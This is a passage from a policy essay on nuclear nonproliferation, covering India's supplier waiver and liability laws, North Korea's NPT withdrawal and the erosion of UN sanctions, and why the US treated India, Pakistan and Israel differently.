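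In exchange, India gained access to the world market almost at once. France signed a cooperation agreement on 30 September 2008, and Russia followed in December. The French company AREVA supplied 300 tonnes of uranium, and Kazakhstan began shipping uranium under a six-year agreement. In June 2010, even Canada signed an agreement allowing it to sell uranium to India.

The imports may also have helped India's weapons programme indirectly, because uranium that India no longer needs for its inspected reactors can go to uninspected ones. Kimball warned that foreign fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium "to be used exclusively for bomb-making". "Exclusively" is too strong, since the eight uninspected power reactors also need domestic uranium to generate electricity. Still, the waiver gave India more freedom to expand its arsenal, however much of that freedom it used.

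The exchange was therefore generous to India. Its defenders mainly argue that the old restrictions had failed to make India disarm, and that some inspection of its reactors was better than none. That is a reasonable case for making a deal, but it does not explain why the suppliers settled for so little, especially on testing and fissile material. They probably had more bargaining power than they used, since India badly wanted the trade and any member of the group could have refused its consent.

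### Why few foreign reactors followed

India had expected reactors as well as fuel. In September 2008, its foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, wrote in a letter that India intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American nuclear capacity. India's total nuclear capacity in August 2026 was less than that, at 8,780 megawatts according to Outlook Business. American companies have not built any of the capacity India intended to buy.

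The biggest obstacle was one of India's own laws. The usual international practice is to make a reactor's operator liable for accident damage and to protect the companies that supplied the equipment, but India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of August 2010 allowed the operator to recover money from suppliers if their equipment or services were defective. This exposed suppliers to "open ended liability", according to *SHANTI Act*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, and was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market.

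American, French and Russian officials all raised the liability problem with India. India signed an international convention on nuclear liability in October 2010 and published regulations the following year, but the United States remained dissatisfied. In 2012 the American company Westinghouse and India's state nuclear operator agreed only to negotiate a contract for preliminary work. In 2019 the American and Indian governments were still promising to build "six U.S. nuclear power plants" in India, ThePrint reported. Of the three countries, only Russia went on to build more reactors in India, at Kudankulam.

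This delay came from India's domestic politics rather than from a continuing penalty for its bomb. The foreign governments concerned wanted to sell, but India's liability law made the purchases difficult. Although the law reduced the value of the waiver in practice, another country hoping for similar treatment would have little reason to see it as a warning.

In June 2011 the suppliers tightened one rule, agreeing that enrichment and reprocessing technology should go only to NPT members in good standing, which excludes India. Rice had promised to pursue such a ban to win Berman's support for the bilateral agreement in Congress. The rule applies to every state outside the treaty, so it did not formally withdraw India's waiver. It denied India the "full" cooperation promised in the 2005 joint statement, but its practical effect was limited because India already had its own enrichment and reprocessing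 plants.

### The SHANTI Act

India removed much of the liability problem in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. Parliament passed the act within a week of its introduction, and the president assented on 20 December. According to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* (2025), it replaces both the liability law of 2010 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, which had kept private companies out of nuclear power. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if the contract between them provides for it or if someone caused the damage deliberately.

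The act also allows private Indian companies to own and run nuclear plants. Companies incorporated abroad still cannot hold a licence, according to the legal publisher Mondaq, so a foreign manufacturer needs an Indian customer or partner. The government wants 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, more than ten times the current level.

Progress in 2026 consisted mostly of drafting rules. On 23 July the government told parliament that it had issued no private nuclear licences because the rules were not finished, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). It published the draft on 14 August and invited comments until 4 September. Under the draft, the regulator in the country of origin must already have approved a foreign design, and a reactor of that type must be operating somewhere, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins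 public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). This would rule out many of the small reactors that companies are still developing.

American companies prepared detailed comments on the draft rules, and NTPC, India's state-owned power company, asked for faster licensing and fewer limits on new companies, according to Business Standard's *NTPC suggests four amendments to draft SHANTI rules for nuclear power* (2026). Russia again seemed closest to a sale. On 1 December the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported in the headline of *Россия и Индия договорились о сооружении АЭС большой и малой мощности* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to build large and small nuclear plants at a new Indian site. In the article itself, Alexei Likhachev, the head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, said only that the documents were ready and that he hoped India would approve them.

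### The membership India still lacks

India has been trying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself. The United States announced its support in November 2010, and the group discussed Indian membership in 2011 and 2012 without deciding. India formally applied in May 2016, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* reports. That year's plenary meeting also ended without a decision, and members agreed only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT.

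Ten years later India was still seeking membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, attributes the delay to the consensus rule, opposition from China and some European governments, and India's position outside the NPT. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the application during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026). Such support helps India, but any one member can still block its admission.

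The waiver already lets India buy reactors and fuel without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership would bring prestige and a vote on rules that India has promised to follow. At present the group's chair only consults India about changes to the guidelines, and members can adopt them without India's consent, as they did with the 2011 restriction. A vote could also protect the waiver, because India could block a proposal to cut off its supplies if it tested another nuclear weapon.

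## Sanctions on North Korea and their erosion

North Korea has never had a waiver like India's. Since 2006 the UN Security Council has banned most of what the country used to export, and has lifted none of those bans. But China and Russia, which voted for all of them, no longer enforce them consistently, and other governments have begun to treat North Korea as a country that will keep its weapons.

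The sanctions also started late. The Security Council imposed none until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, more than three years after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

### The right to leave the treaty

Article X(1) of the NPT allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, and the notice must describe the events.

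The withdrawing government makes this decision itself, but the treaty's drafters wanted the Council to have a chance to respond. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, describe the drafting in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The negotiators took most of the clause's wording from a 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests. That treaty required notice only to the other members, so the negotiators added notice to the Council and a statement of reasons. Brazil complained that the additions narrowed the right to withdraw. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, the Soviet representative agreed that they did but defended them by pointing to the Council's responsibility for international peace.

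Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Security Council can forbid a withdrawal. It probably can, but that power comes from the UN Charter, which allows the Council to act against any threat to the peace. Article X only gives the Council three months' warning. If the Council does nothing, the treaty names no other body that could reject a government's reasons for withdrawing.

### How North Korea used it

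North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not sign its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took samples from the equipment and the waste. Some of the plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors can use the proportions to work out when the plutonium was separated. Peh and Park (2026) report in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the samples pointed to three operations between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea might have 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one or two bombs.

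The inspectors asked to see two waste sites that could have settled the matter. North Korea refused, and refused again when the IAEA demanded a special inspection. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, citing a joint US-South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged lack of impartiality. Bunn and Timerbaev consider both reasons inadequate. The two allies had held many such exercises before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991.

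In May 1993 the Security Council passed Resolution 825, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but did not order it to do anything. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for energy aid and relief from American economic sanctions. Inspectors could monitor the freeze, but they lost the authority to look for undeclared activities elsewhere. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the agreement collapsed.

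North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. By its own calculation, 89 days of the notice period had already passed in 1993, so it had to give the other members only one more day's notice.

There are good reasons to doubt that calculation. North Korea had cancelled the notice it was now relying on, and a ten-year-old military exercise was a weak reason for leaving in 2003. North Korea also had newer complaints, including President Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil", but these did not appear in the 1993 notice. But far more than three months have passed since January 2003, so the objection about notice now looks rather technical. Bunn and Timerbaev accept this and base their case on the weakness of North Korea's reasons.

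The other members of the NPT have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a party. At treaty conferences the chair's staff kept the country's nameplate behind a desk, to avoid implying either that it was still a member or that it had left. Ford, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation until January 2021, calls this a "charade" in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. The Security Council also avoided the question in 2006, when it ordered North Korea to "act strictly in accordance with the obligations applicable to parties" to the NPT, as quoted by Hiroshima for Peace. That order binds North Korea whether or not it is still a party, so the legal dispute matters less for North Korea than for the next government that wants to leave.

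### Why the Council waited until 2006

After the IAEA referred North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, the Council took no legally binding action for 13 years. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, blames mainly China in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018). China feared that harsh sanctions might bring down the North Korean government, send refugees across the border and leave a unified Korea allied with the United States. In 1993 most of the Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China would not agree. In 2003 China again insisted on negotiations, and from August of that year it hosted six-country talks.

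These worries were reasonable, and the other governments had few good alternatives. President Clinton had considered air strikes on the Yongbyon facilities in 1994 but decided against them because of the likely consequences. But the Council's inaction meant that North Korea could expel the inspectors and separate more plutonium without any UN penalty. The Council did not impose sanctions until five days after the first nuclear test. By then North Korea had what it wanted, and Goldschmidt thinks the sanctions were too late and "much too mild" to change its mind.

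### Proposals to hold a leaver to account

North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT exposed a gap in the rules. A state's full-scope safeguards agreement ends when it leaves the NPT, so, as Goldschmidt points out, a state can build up its nuclear industry under inspection, withdraw, and then use the same plants to make weapons without violating any treaty.

Several governments proposed tighter rules on withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2004 France proposed that a state should remain responsible for violations it had committed as a member, and that it should return nuclear materials, facilities and technology to the countries that had supplied them. Germany went further. It wanted equipment, technology and even know-how to remain in peaceful use forever, and any state that was violating the treaty to be denied the right to withdraw. Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton proposed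 that everything nuclear in a country's possession on the day it left should stay under safeguards, whoever had built it. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all suppliers to stop nuclear cooperation with any state that withdrew.

Goldschmidt developed the most detailed scheme over more than a decade. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), he recommended that the Security Council adopt a general resolution, naming no country, before the next crisis. The resolution would declare that withdrawal by a state in violation of its safeguards agreement is a threat to international peace, the finding that allows the Council to impose binding measures. The state would have to surrender all the materials and equipment it had received under safeguards. In *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (Goldschmidt, 2011), he argued that governments would accept such rules more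 easily before they knew which state the rules would affect.

He later added a way to reduce the risk of a veto. Each of the five permanent members would state that it did not intend to block sanctions on a withdrawing state if it was the only one of the five opposed. The statement would not be binding, but it might still have mattered in 1993, when China appears to have been the only permanent member opposed to sanctions.

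Goldschmidt's most practical idea was that suppliers should demand an older type of safeguards agreement before delivering any enrichment or reprocessing technology. These agreements cover individual facilities and remain in force when a state leaves the NPT. The condition needs no Security Council vote during a crisis, and the buyer has a reason to accept it because it wants the technology. A government could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would clearly breach an agreement separate from the NPT.

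None of these measures would have recovered much from North Korea. The reactor that produced its plutonium was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and the uranium probably came from North Korean mines, as Bunn and Rhinelander note. Nobody can return the training the Soviet Union provided. A duty to give back what others supplied works best against a state that depends on imported plants and fuel. The German proposal and the Stanford-Princeton one would have covered more, but would also have needed stronger enforcement.

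The only official result was the Security Council's Resolution 1887 of 2009. It urged exporters to require that safeguards continue on the items they supply, and on material made with those items, even if the buyer ends its agreement with the IAEA. The resolution is not binding and does not cover what a country builds itself.

Ford gives several reasons for the lack of progress. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey might want to leave the NPT one day and have no interest in making it harder. Russia and China, in his view, tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned countries consider the treaty unfair and refuse to weaken their right to leave it, even when a proposal applies only to states that have violated it. Ford was an American official, and his account of Russian and Chinese motives is hostile, though their votes on North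 Korea are consistent with it.

Ford himself also objects that if American alliances collapsed and Russia was about to invade Poland, it would be hard to tell Poland that it had no right to a nuclear deterrent. He concludes that governments should discourage almost all withdrawals but should not make withdrawal impossible. New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* describes a further difficulty with automatic penalties. If an IAEA finding triggered sanctions, the IAEA's board would in effect make a decision that the UN Charter gives to the Security Council. In June 2025, a commentary in Breaking Defense, written with Iran in mind, again called for automatic penalties that would apply to any country.

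### What the sanctions banned

The Council tightened the sanctions after most of North Korea's nuclear tests and several of its missile tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, lists the main steps, and Uppsala University's *North Korea* describes the August 2017 resolution in more detail.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
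| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Embargo on arms and luxury goods, asset freezes, travel bans |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test | Ban on supplying aviation fuel |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Bans on further mineral exports and on selling it helicopters |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | Bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood, and on new joint ventures |
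| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Bans on textile exports and natural gas imports, limits on oil supplies and on workers abroad |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile test | Lower limit on refined oil, and an order to send North Korean workers home within two years |

Resolutions in 2009 and 2013 added cargo inspections and financial controls. Until 2016, sanctions mostly targeted the weapons programme and the ruling elite. Later sanctions targeted the whole economy, and were possible only because China dropped its opposition. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* limited refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year.

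Sanctions severely reduced North Korea's recorded trade. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by about 86 percent in 2018, to roughly $240 million, and that the economy shrank by about 4 percent. Such estimates rely on what trading partners report, so they miss smuggling. The effect of sanctions in later years is harder to isolate because North Korea closed its borders in 2020 to keep out Covid-19.

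Many governments never reported on how they were applying the sanctions. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* counted reports from 110 of the UN's 193 members on Resolution 2270, but from only 60 on Resolution 2397. A missing report does not prove that a state ignored the sanctions, since small countries with no North Korean trade may not have bothered to write one.

### How North Korea got around them

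China and Russia matter far more than those countries. Michigan Public's *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?* (August 2026) reports that monitors and think tanks accuse both of supplying refined oil and buying North Korean coal in violation of the sanctions. Both governments deny it. Russia has also bought North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine and used North Korean soldiers there. In July 2026, President Zelenskyy said Russia was preparing to receive another 30,000 soldiers.

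The United States left gaps too. Its own sanctions can cut foreign companies off from the American financial system if they trade with North Korea. But according to an analysis from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, it avoided using them against politically difficult Chinese targets and slowed new measures during President Trump's first-term negotiations with Kim Jong Un. North Korea exploited these gaps with its merchant ships, diplomats and IT workers who take remote jobs abroad.

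Theft has become another large source of money. The US Treasury said in November 2025 that hackers linked to North Korea had stolen more than $3 billion in three years, mostly in cryptocurrency (Davenport 2025, *North Korea Appears to Reject Trump's Offer for Talks*). That is about $1 billion a year, four times the value of the country's recorded exports in 2018. Trade bans cannot block this income, though North Korea probably keeps less than the full amount because it has to launder the money through intermediaries in China, Russia and elsewhere.

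Meanwhile, North Korea's arsenal grew. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the country has about 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more. Kim said in June 2026 that its capacity to produce such material had more than doubled in five years. Since 2021 North Korea has also tested a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which shortens the warning before a launch, and has probably deployed smaller nuclear weapons for battlefield use.

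### The move towards de facto acceptance

De facto acceptance means treating a state as nuclear-armed in practice while leaving the legal penalties in place. A government can do this without announcing it, so most of the evidence concerns what officials have stopped demanding and enforcing.

From 2009, a UN panel of experts investigated sanctions violations for the Security Council, which had to renew the panel's mandate about once a year. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, later formed their own monitoring team, which has no UN authority. The sanctions themselves remain in force. Russia could not end them with a veto because they have no expiry date, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

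In September 2024 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that North Korean denuclearization "no longer makes any sense". American language then began to shift. In January 2025 Pete Hegseth, then Trump's nominee for defence secretary, wrote of North Korea's "status as a nuclear power" (Davenport, 2025, *North Korea Rejects U.S. Goal of Denuclearization*). On 24 October 2025 Trump called the country "sort of a nuclear power" and then suggested that he might offer sanctions relief to bring Kim to talks. The US National Security Strategy published at the end of that year did not mention North Korea or denuclearization, although earlier strategies had.

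Formal American policy did not change. The United States repeated its commitment to denuclearization with Japan and South Korea in February 2025 and with South Korea again that November, and it imposed new sanctions on people who laundered North Korean money. SeungHwan Kim (2026), in *When Recognition Becomes a Risk*, argues that Trump's informal remarks still matter because North Korea can quote them in any negotiation. That seems right, although other governments know that Trump speaks loosely on many subjects.

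Kim Jong Un said on 26 February 2026, at the end of his party's congress, that there was "no reason" North Korea and the United States could not get on well if Washington respected his country's position as its constitution describes it. North Korea had written its nuclear status into the constitution in 2023. Davenport (2026), in *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*, also noted that the American intelligence agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment left out the 2025 edition's accusation that Kim was trying to intimidate the United States into dropping its opposition to his weapons.

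China's position is less clear. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the White House stated that they had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". Asked the next day whether this was accurate, a Chinese spokesperson replied only that China's policy was consistent (Davenport, *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization*, 2026). Xi then met Kim in Pyongyang on 8 June. State media in both countries wrote thousands of words about the meeting without mentioning the nuclear programme (ABC News, *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift*, 2026). One explanation is that pressure on North Korea would probably achieve nothing except worse relations (Chen, *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?*, 2026).

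South Korea adjusted its policy that summer. On 23 July the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said the government would first seek a freeze of North Korea's nuclear programme and offer concessions for steps short of disarmament. Disarmament remains the eventual aim, and Lee Ho-ryung of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a government think tank, considers the change largely rhetorical. Still, South Korea, which has more to fear from these weapons than almost any other country, no longer makes immediate disarmament the starting point for talks.

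Trump spent the following months trying to arrange a meeting with Kim, and in August he said he expected to see him before the end of the year. Kim ignored an offer to meet during Trump's visit to Asia in November, and days later toured plants that produce nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). At the start of December, Kim went to Beijing for the first official state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982. The published summaries of the last three meetings between Xi and Kim all leave out denuclearization, according to Feng's *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* (2026). South Korea's government does not believe China has endorsed the weapons, but it has warned Beijing that playing down the issue could look like tacit approval.

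Just before the trip, Kim said that North Korea would "never seek the recognition and approval of anyone", which is hard to reconcile with his demand in February. He may have been holding out for larger concessions, or he may think he no longer needs recognition from Washington now that China receives him with full honours. Feng still expects him to ask for recognition before agreeing to meet Trump, and then to ask for an end to the UN sanctions.

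North Korea's gains are much less secure than India's. No exporter may lawfully sell it a reactor, and buying its coal, textiles and seafood is still illegal. A new government in Washington or Seoul could return to the old demands within a day. But North Korea has promised nothing in return for these gains.

### Whether the sanctions failed

The sanctions have failed to achieve their stated purpose. The Council ordered North Korea to give up its weapons, but the country now has dozens more than it had in 2006. The United States Studies Centre's analysis includes an early 2026 survey of more than 70 nuclear weapons experts, who on average gave North Korean disarmament by 2035 a probability of 3 percent, the lowest of the six scenarios. *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) concludes that the United States should stop demanding disarmament and negotiate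 limits on the arsenal.

But governments never applied the sanctions at full strength for long. The strictest measures date from 2017, and Chinese and Russian enforcement was already weakening by the end of that decade. According to the same analysis, North Korea never came close enough to economic ruin to have to choose between its weapons and its survival. The case therefore provides little evidence about what sanctions could achieve if a country's main trading partners kept enforcing them, though it does show how hard it is to keep those partners enforcing sanctions that have downsides for them.

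On a more favourable reading, the sanctions contained the programme. They removed most of North Korea's legal export income and forced it into smuggling and theft, which are riskier and probably more expensive. The Sydney analysis still supports them as a way to slow the programme and gain time. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody can observe the arsenal North Korea would have built without sanctions, and the period in which Kim claims production doubled fell entirely under the strictest sanctions.

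The sanctions may also have warned other countries. No other state has left the NPT since 2003, although Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia have all threatened to. But most governments never wanted to leave, and fear of becoming as poor and isolated as North Korea is only one possible reason the others have stayed. SeungHwan Kim cites a survey in which 76.2 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, even after watching the sanctions on their neighbour for 20 years. North Korea's growing arsenal apparently worries them more than the prospect of being sanctioned themselves.

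Peh and Park argue that the NPT and the IAEA should be judged by whether they detect violations and report them to those who can act, not by whether they prevent the spread of weapons, as critics judge them, because neither has the power to enforce anything. By that standard, the inspections of 1992 and 1993 succeeded. A small team used traces of plutonium to show that North Korea's declaration was false, even though the team could not enter the most important sites. The finding gave the Security Council a basis for Resolution 825 that did not depend on American intelligence. It also helped bring about the Agreed Framework, which delayed the plutonium programme for about eight years.

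This is a fair correction to the view that the whole system failed, but it has limits, some of which Peh and Park acknowledge. Inspectors did not discover the enrichment programme that surfaced in 2002, because the Agreed Framework kept them away from undeclared sites. The study also stops in 2003, before the years in which the Council might have acted on what it knew. The Council eventually imposed sanctions in response to a nuclear explosion that North Korea itself had announced, 13 years after the inspectors had raised the alarm.

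## Why the three countries were treated differently

China received the most foreign help and got the best terms, so the amount of help a country turned into weapons cannot explain how other governments treated it. Five other explanations are plausible, and the historical record could contradict each of them.

- Type of promise: governments punish a broken treaty more than a stretched assurance. Countries that broke the same kind of promise should then fare about equally.
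- Timing: countries that tested before the NPT's cut-off date gain acceptance, and later ones face lasting penalties. A latecomer that escaped penalties would count against this.
- Value to the leading powers: governments forgive a country they want as a partner or a customer. A wanted country that stayed under penalties would count against this, as would an unimportant one that gained acceptance.
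- Later conduct: governments accept a country that keeps its technology to itself and punish one that passes it on. An exporter of weapons technology that kept its good standing would be a counterexample.
- Form of government: democracies gain acceptance and dictatorships do not.

### China, India and North Korea

North Korea's harsh treatment does little to show which of these explanations is right, because all five predict it. North Korea broke a treaty, tested almost 40 years after the cut-off, offered the leading powers little, sold missile and nuclear technology abroad, and is a dictatorship. The recent weakening of the sanctions is more informative. Russia shut down the UN's monitoring panel after starting to buy North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. North Korea's treaty record and government had not changed, but it was as useful to Russia as it had been in decades.

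China is a counterexample to two of the explanations. It was a dictatorship when the NPT's drafters recognized it and when the United States lifted its embargo. It also supplied Pakistan with M-11 missile technology in the early 1990s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010). The Nuclear Suppliers Group still admitted China in 2004.

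China's value to the leading powers explains only part of its treatment. Both superpowers were on bad terms with China when they agreed on the 1967 cut-off. China's value explains the American opening of 1971 much better, because by then the United States wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

India is harder to interpret because much of what favoured its acceptance in 2008 was already true in 1974. By 2008 its treaty record, strategic value, export record and form of government all counted in its favour. But in 1974 India was already a democracy, had never signed the NPT and had not spread weapons technology, and it still lost most of its access to nuclear trade for decades. Those unchanged facts cannot explain why the United States changed its policy in 2005. By then, India's economy had grown quickly and some American officials had begun to worry about China's rise.

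Timing explains India's legal status but not its waiver. In *The Butterfly Chase*, Chellaney argues that India could have escaped the "NPT trap" by testing in the mid-1960s, when it first had the ability. He is probably right that an early test would have brought recognition, but the waiver later gave India much of the practical benefit of recognition.

### How Washington explained its choice

The Bush administration defended the India deal partly on principle. The White House's replies to critics, *India Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2006), point out that Iran and North Korea signed the NPT and then secretly broke their commitments, whereas India never signed. They also describe India as a peaceful democracy with a strong record of not spreading nuclear technology. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice made the same case to Congress in April 2006, saying that Iran and North Korea were violating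 their obligations to the IAEA while India would be taking on new ones (hearing record, House Committee on International Relations, *The U.S.–India Global Partnership*, 2006).

This argument has some force. India could have sold its technology but did not, even though no treaty required it to hold back. Ashley Tellis, an adviser who promoted the deal within the administration, argued at the time that this restraint was entirely India's choice and could therefore end, so an agreement that made it binding was worth concessions. Perkovich, in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, found it strange to bribe India to do what a responsible country should do anyway. The deal's supporters replied that "virtue is not its own reward."

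The strategic argument was at least as prominent. Rice called India "a rising global power" that could help to stabilize Asia. Tellis (2023), in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement*, writes that the deal's premise was that India's weapons did not threaten American interests, and so should not stand in the way of nuclear trade or of a partnership to preserve the balance of power in Asia. In his view the weapons are even useful to the United States, because India's ability to resist China ultimately depends on them.

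The idea was old. The Arms Control Association's *Wrong Ends, Means, and Needs* recounts that after China's 1964 test, American officials considered making nuclear weapons available to India while keeping them in American custody. It also quotes Robert Blackwill, Bush's former ambassador to India, who asked why the United States should limit India's missiles in ways that could lead to "China's permanent nuclear dominance over democratic India".

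The terms of the deal are better evidence of motive than the speeches. According to Perkovich, the deal's champions persuaded Bush to tell his negotiators that it should not constrain India's strategic capabilities. This made it practically impossible to insist that India sign the test-ban treaty or stop producing fissile material for weapons. Rice told Congress that India would never have accepted a cap on its arsenal unless the cap also bound China and Pakistan. She may have been right, but the instruction kept her negotiators from seriously testing this. The instruction also helps explain why India gave so little in return for the waiver.

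In an article in Outlook India, Robert Einhorn, a former American official responsible for nonproliferation, proposed that the United States and the suppliers open nuclear trade to any country outside the NPT that met set criteria on matters such as testing, fissile material and export controls. A government acting mainly on principle would have had good reason to choose such a rule, but the Bush administration asked for an exemption for India alone. Carnegie Endowment (2006) published a criticism in the administration's own strategic terms, arguing that the United States was raising the value of nuclear weapons, when its interests lay in lowering it, by hinting that a larger Indian arsenal could help to balance China.

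India seems to have mattered more to Washington as a partner than as a customer. Rice told Congress that reactor sales could create 3,000 to 5,000 direct American jobs. Ten years after the waiver, South Asian Voices reported that the expected business had not materialized but that most people in Washington were still pleased with the relationship. Members of Congress also expected India to act as a partner. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat at Rice's hearing, praised India for voting against Iran at the IAEA and warned that military cooperation with Iran would "derail this deal".

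Commercial motives mattered more to the other suppliers. Germany supported the waiver largely so that Indian state buyers would not turn away from German firms, according to Perkovich, and Sweden hoped to sell India conventional weapons. Diplomats and parliamentarians from smaller countries told him that their governments would readily have backed Germany if it had insisted on tougher terms.

The arguments from principle were probably sincere, and they helped make India an acceptable candidate, but strategic interest better explains when the United States acted and how little it asked for.

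### Pakistan

Pakistan never joined the NPT either. The United States treated Pakistan better when it needed Pakistan's help. Washington cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, resumed it in 1981 to secure Pakistani support against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, after those forces had left. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 brought further sanctions.

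In the summer of 2001, officials and members of Congress were calling for an end to the sanctions, mainly those on India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. The attacks of 11 September made Pakistan's help essential for a war in Afghanistan, and when Bush lifted the sanctions on India that month, he lifted those on Pakistan too. A State Department spokesperson explained the decision by saying, "We intend to support those who support us" (Wagner, *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*). Bush's *Memorandum on Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001) cited American national security interests and asked Pakistan for no nuclear concession.

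Other sanctions still blocked most aid, because General Pervez Musharraf had seized power in 1999 and Pakistan had defaulted on American loans. Congress soon allowed Bush to waive those too. This freed Pakistan from most American sanctions for the first time since 1990 (Arms Control Association, 2001). The relief mattered to a government with $32 billion of foreign debt (Carnegie Endowment, 2001).

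But Pakistan did not get a nuclear deal. When a reporter in Islamabad asked Bush about one in March 2006, he replied that Pakistan and India were "different countries with different needs and different histories" (*Remarks Following Discussions With President Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2006). The most important difference in their histories was that A. Q. Khan, a leader of Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. IDSA's *George Bush Puts Pakistan and Pervez Musharraf Out in the Cold* attributes the refusal to Pakistan's poor record on proliferation.

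Pakistan probably lost its chance of a waiver because of Khan's sales, but it kept American support. At the same press conference, Bush called Pakistan "an important partner in fighting proliferation". Pakistan was also a much smaller market for reactors than India, which is another possible explanation for the refusal.

### Israel

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), but it has never announced one. In 1969 senior American officials wanted to stop the programme, and some proposed withholding the Phantom fighter jets Israel had ordered. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) describes how President Nixon overruled these officials.

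Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. No record of the conversation has surfaced, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test or declare a weapon and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her. Israel told the United States in February 1970 that it would not sign the NPT, and the White House later ended the annual American visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, had written that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

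Israel's case seriously weakens the explanation based on broken promises. Israel had pledged not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Paul Warnke, an American negotiator, took this to rule out possessing them, while the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought it ruled out only a test or a public acknowledgement. Their disagreement closely resembles India's dispute with its suppliers over the word "peaceful", yet Israel kept its jets while India lost its suppliers after 1974.

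One difference between them is that India exploded its device openly. Or Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes informal deals in which the United States overlooked the nuclear programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan as long as they did not test. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) found that the United States had first tried to stop all three from getting the bomb, and turned to preventing tests and other further steps only when that failed.

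### South Africa

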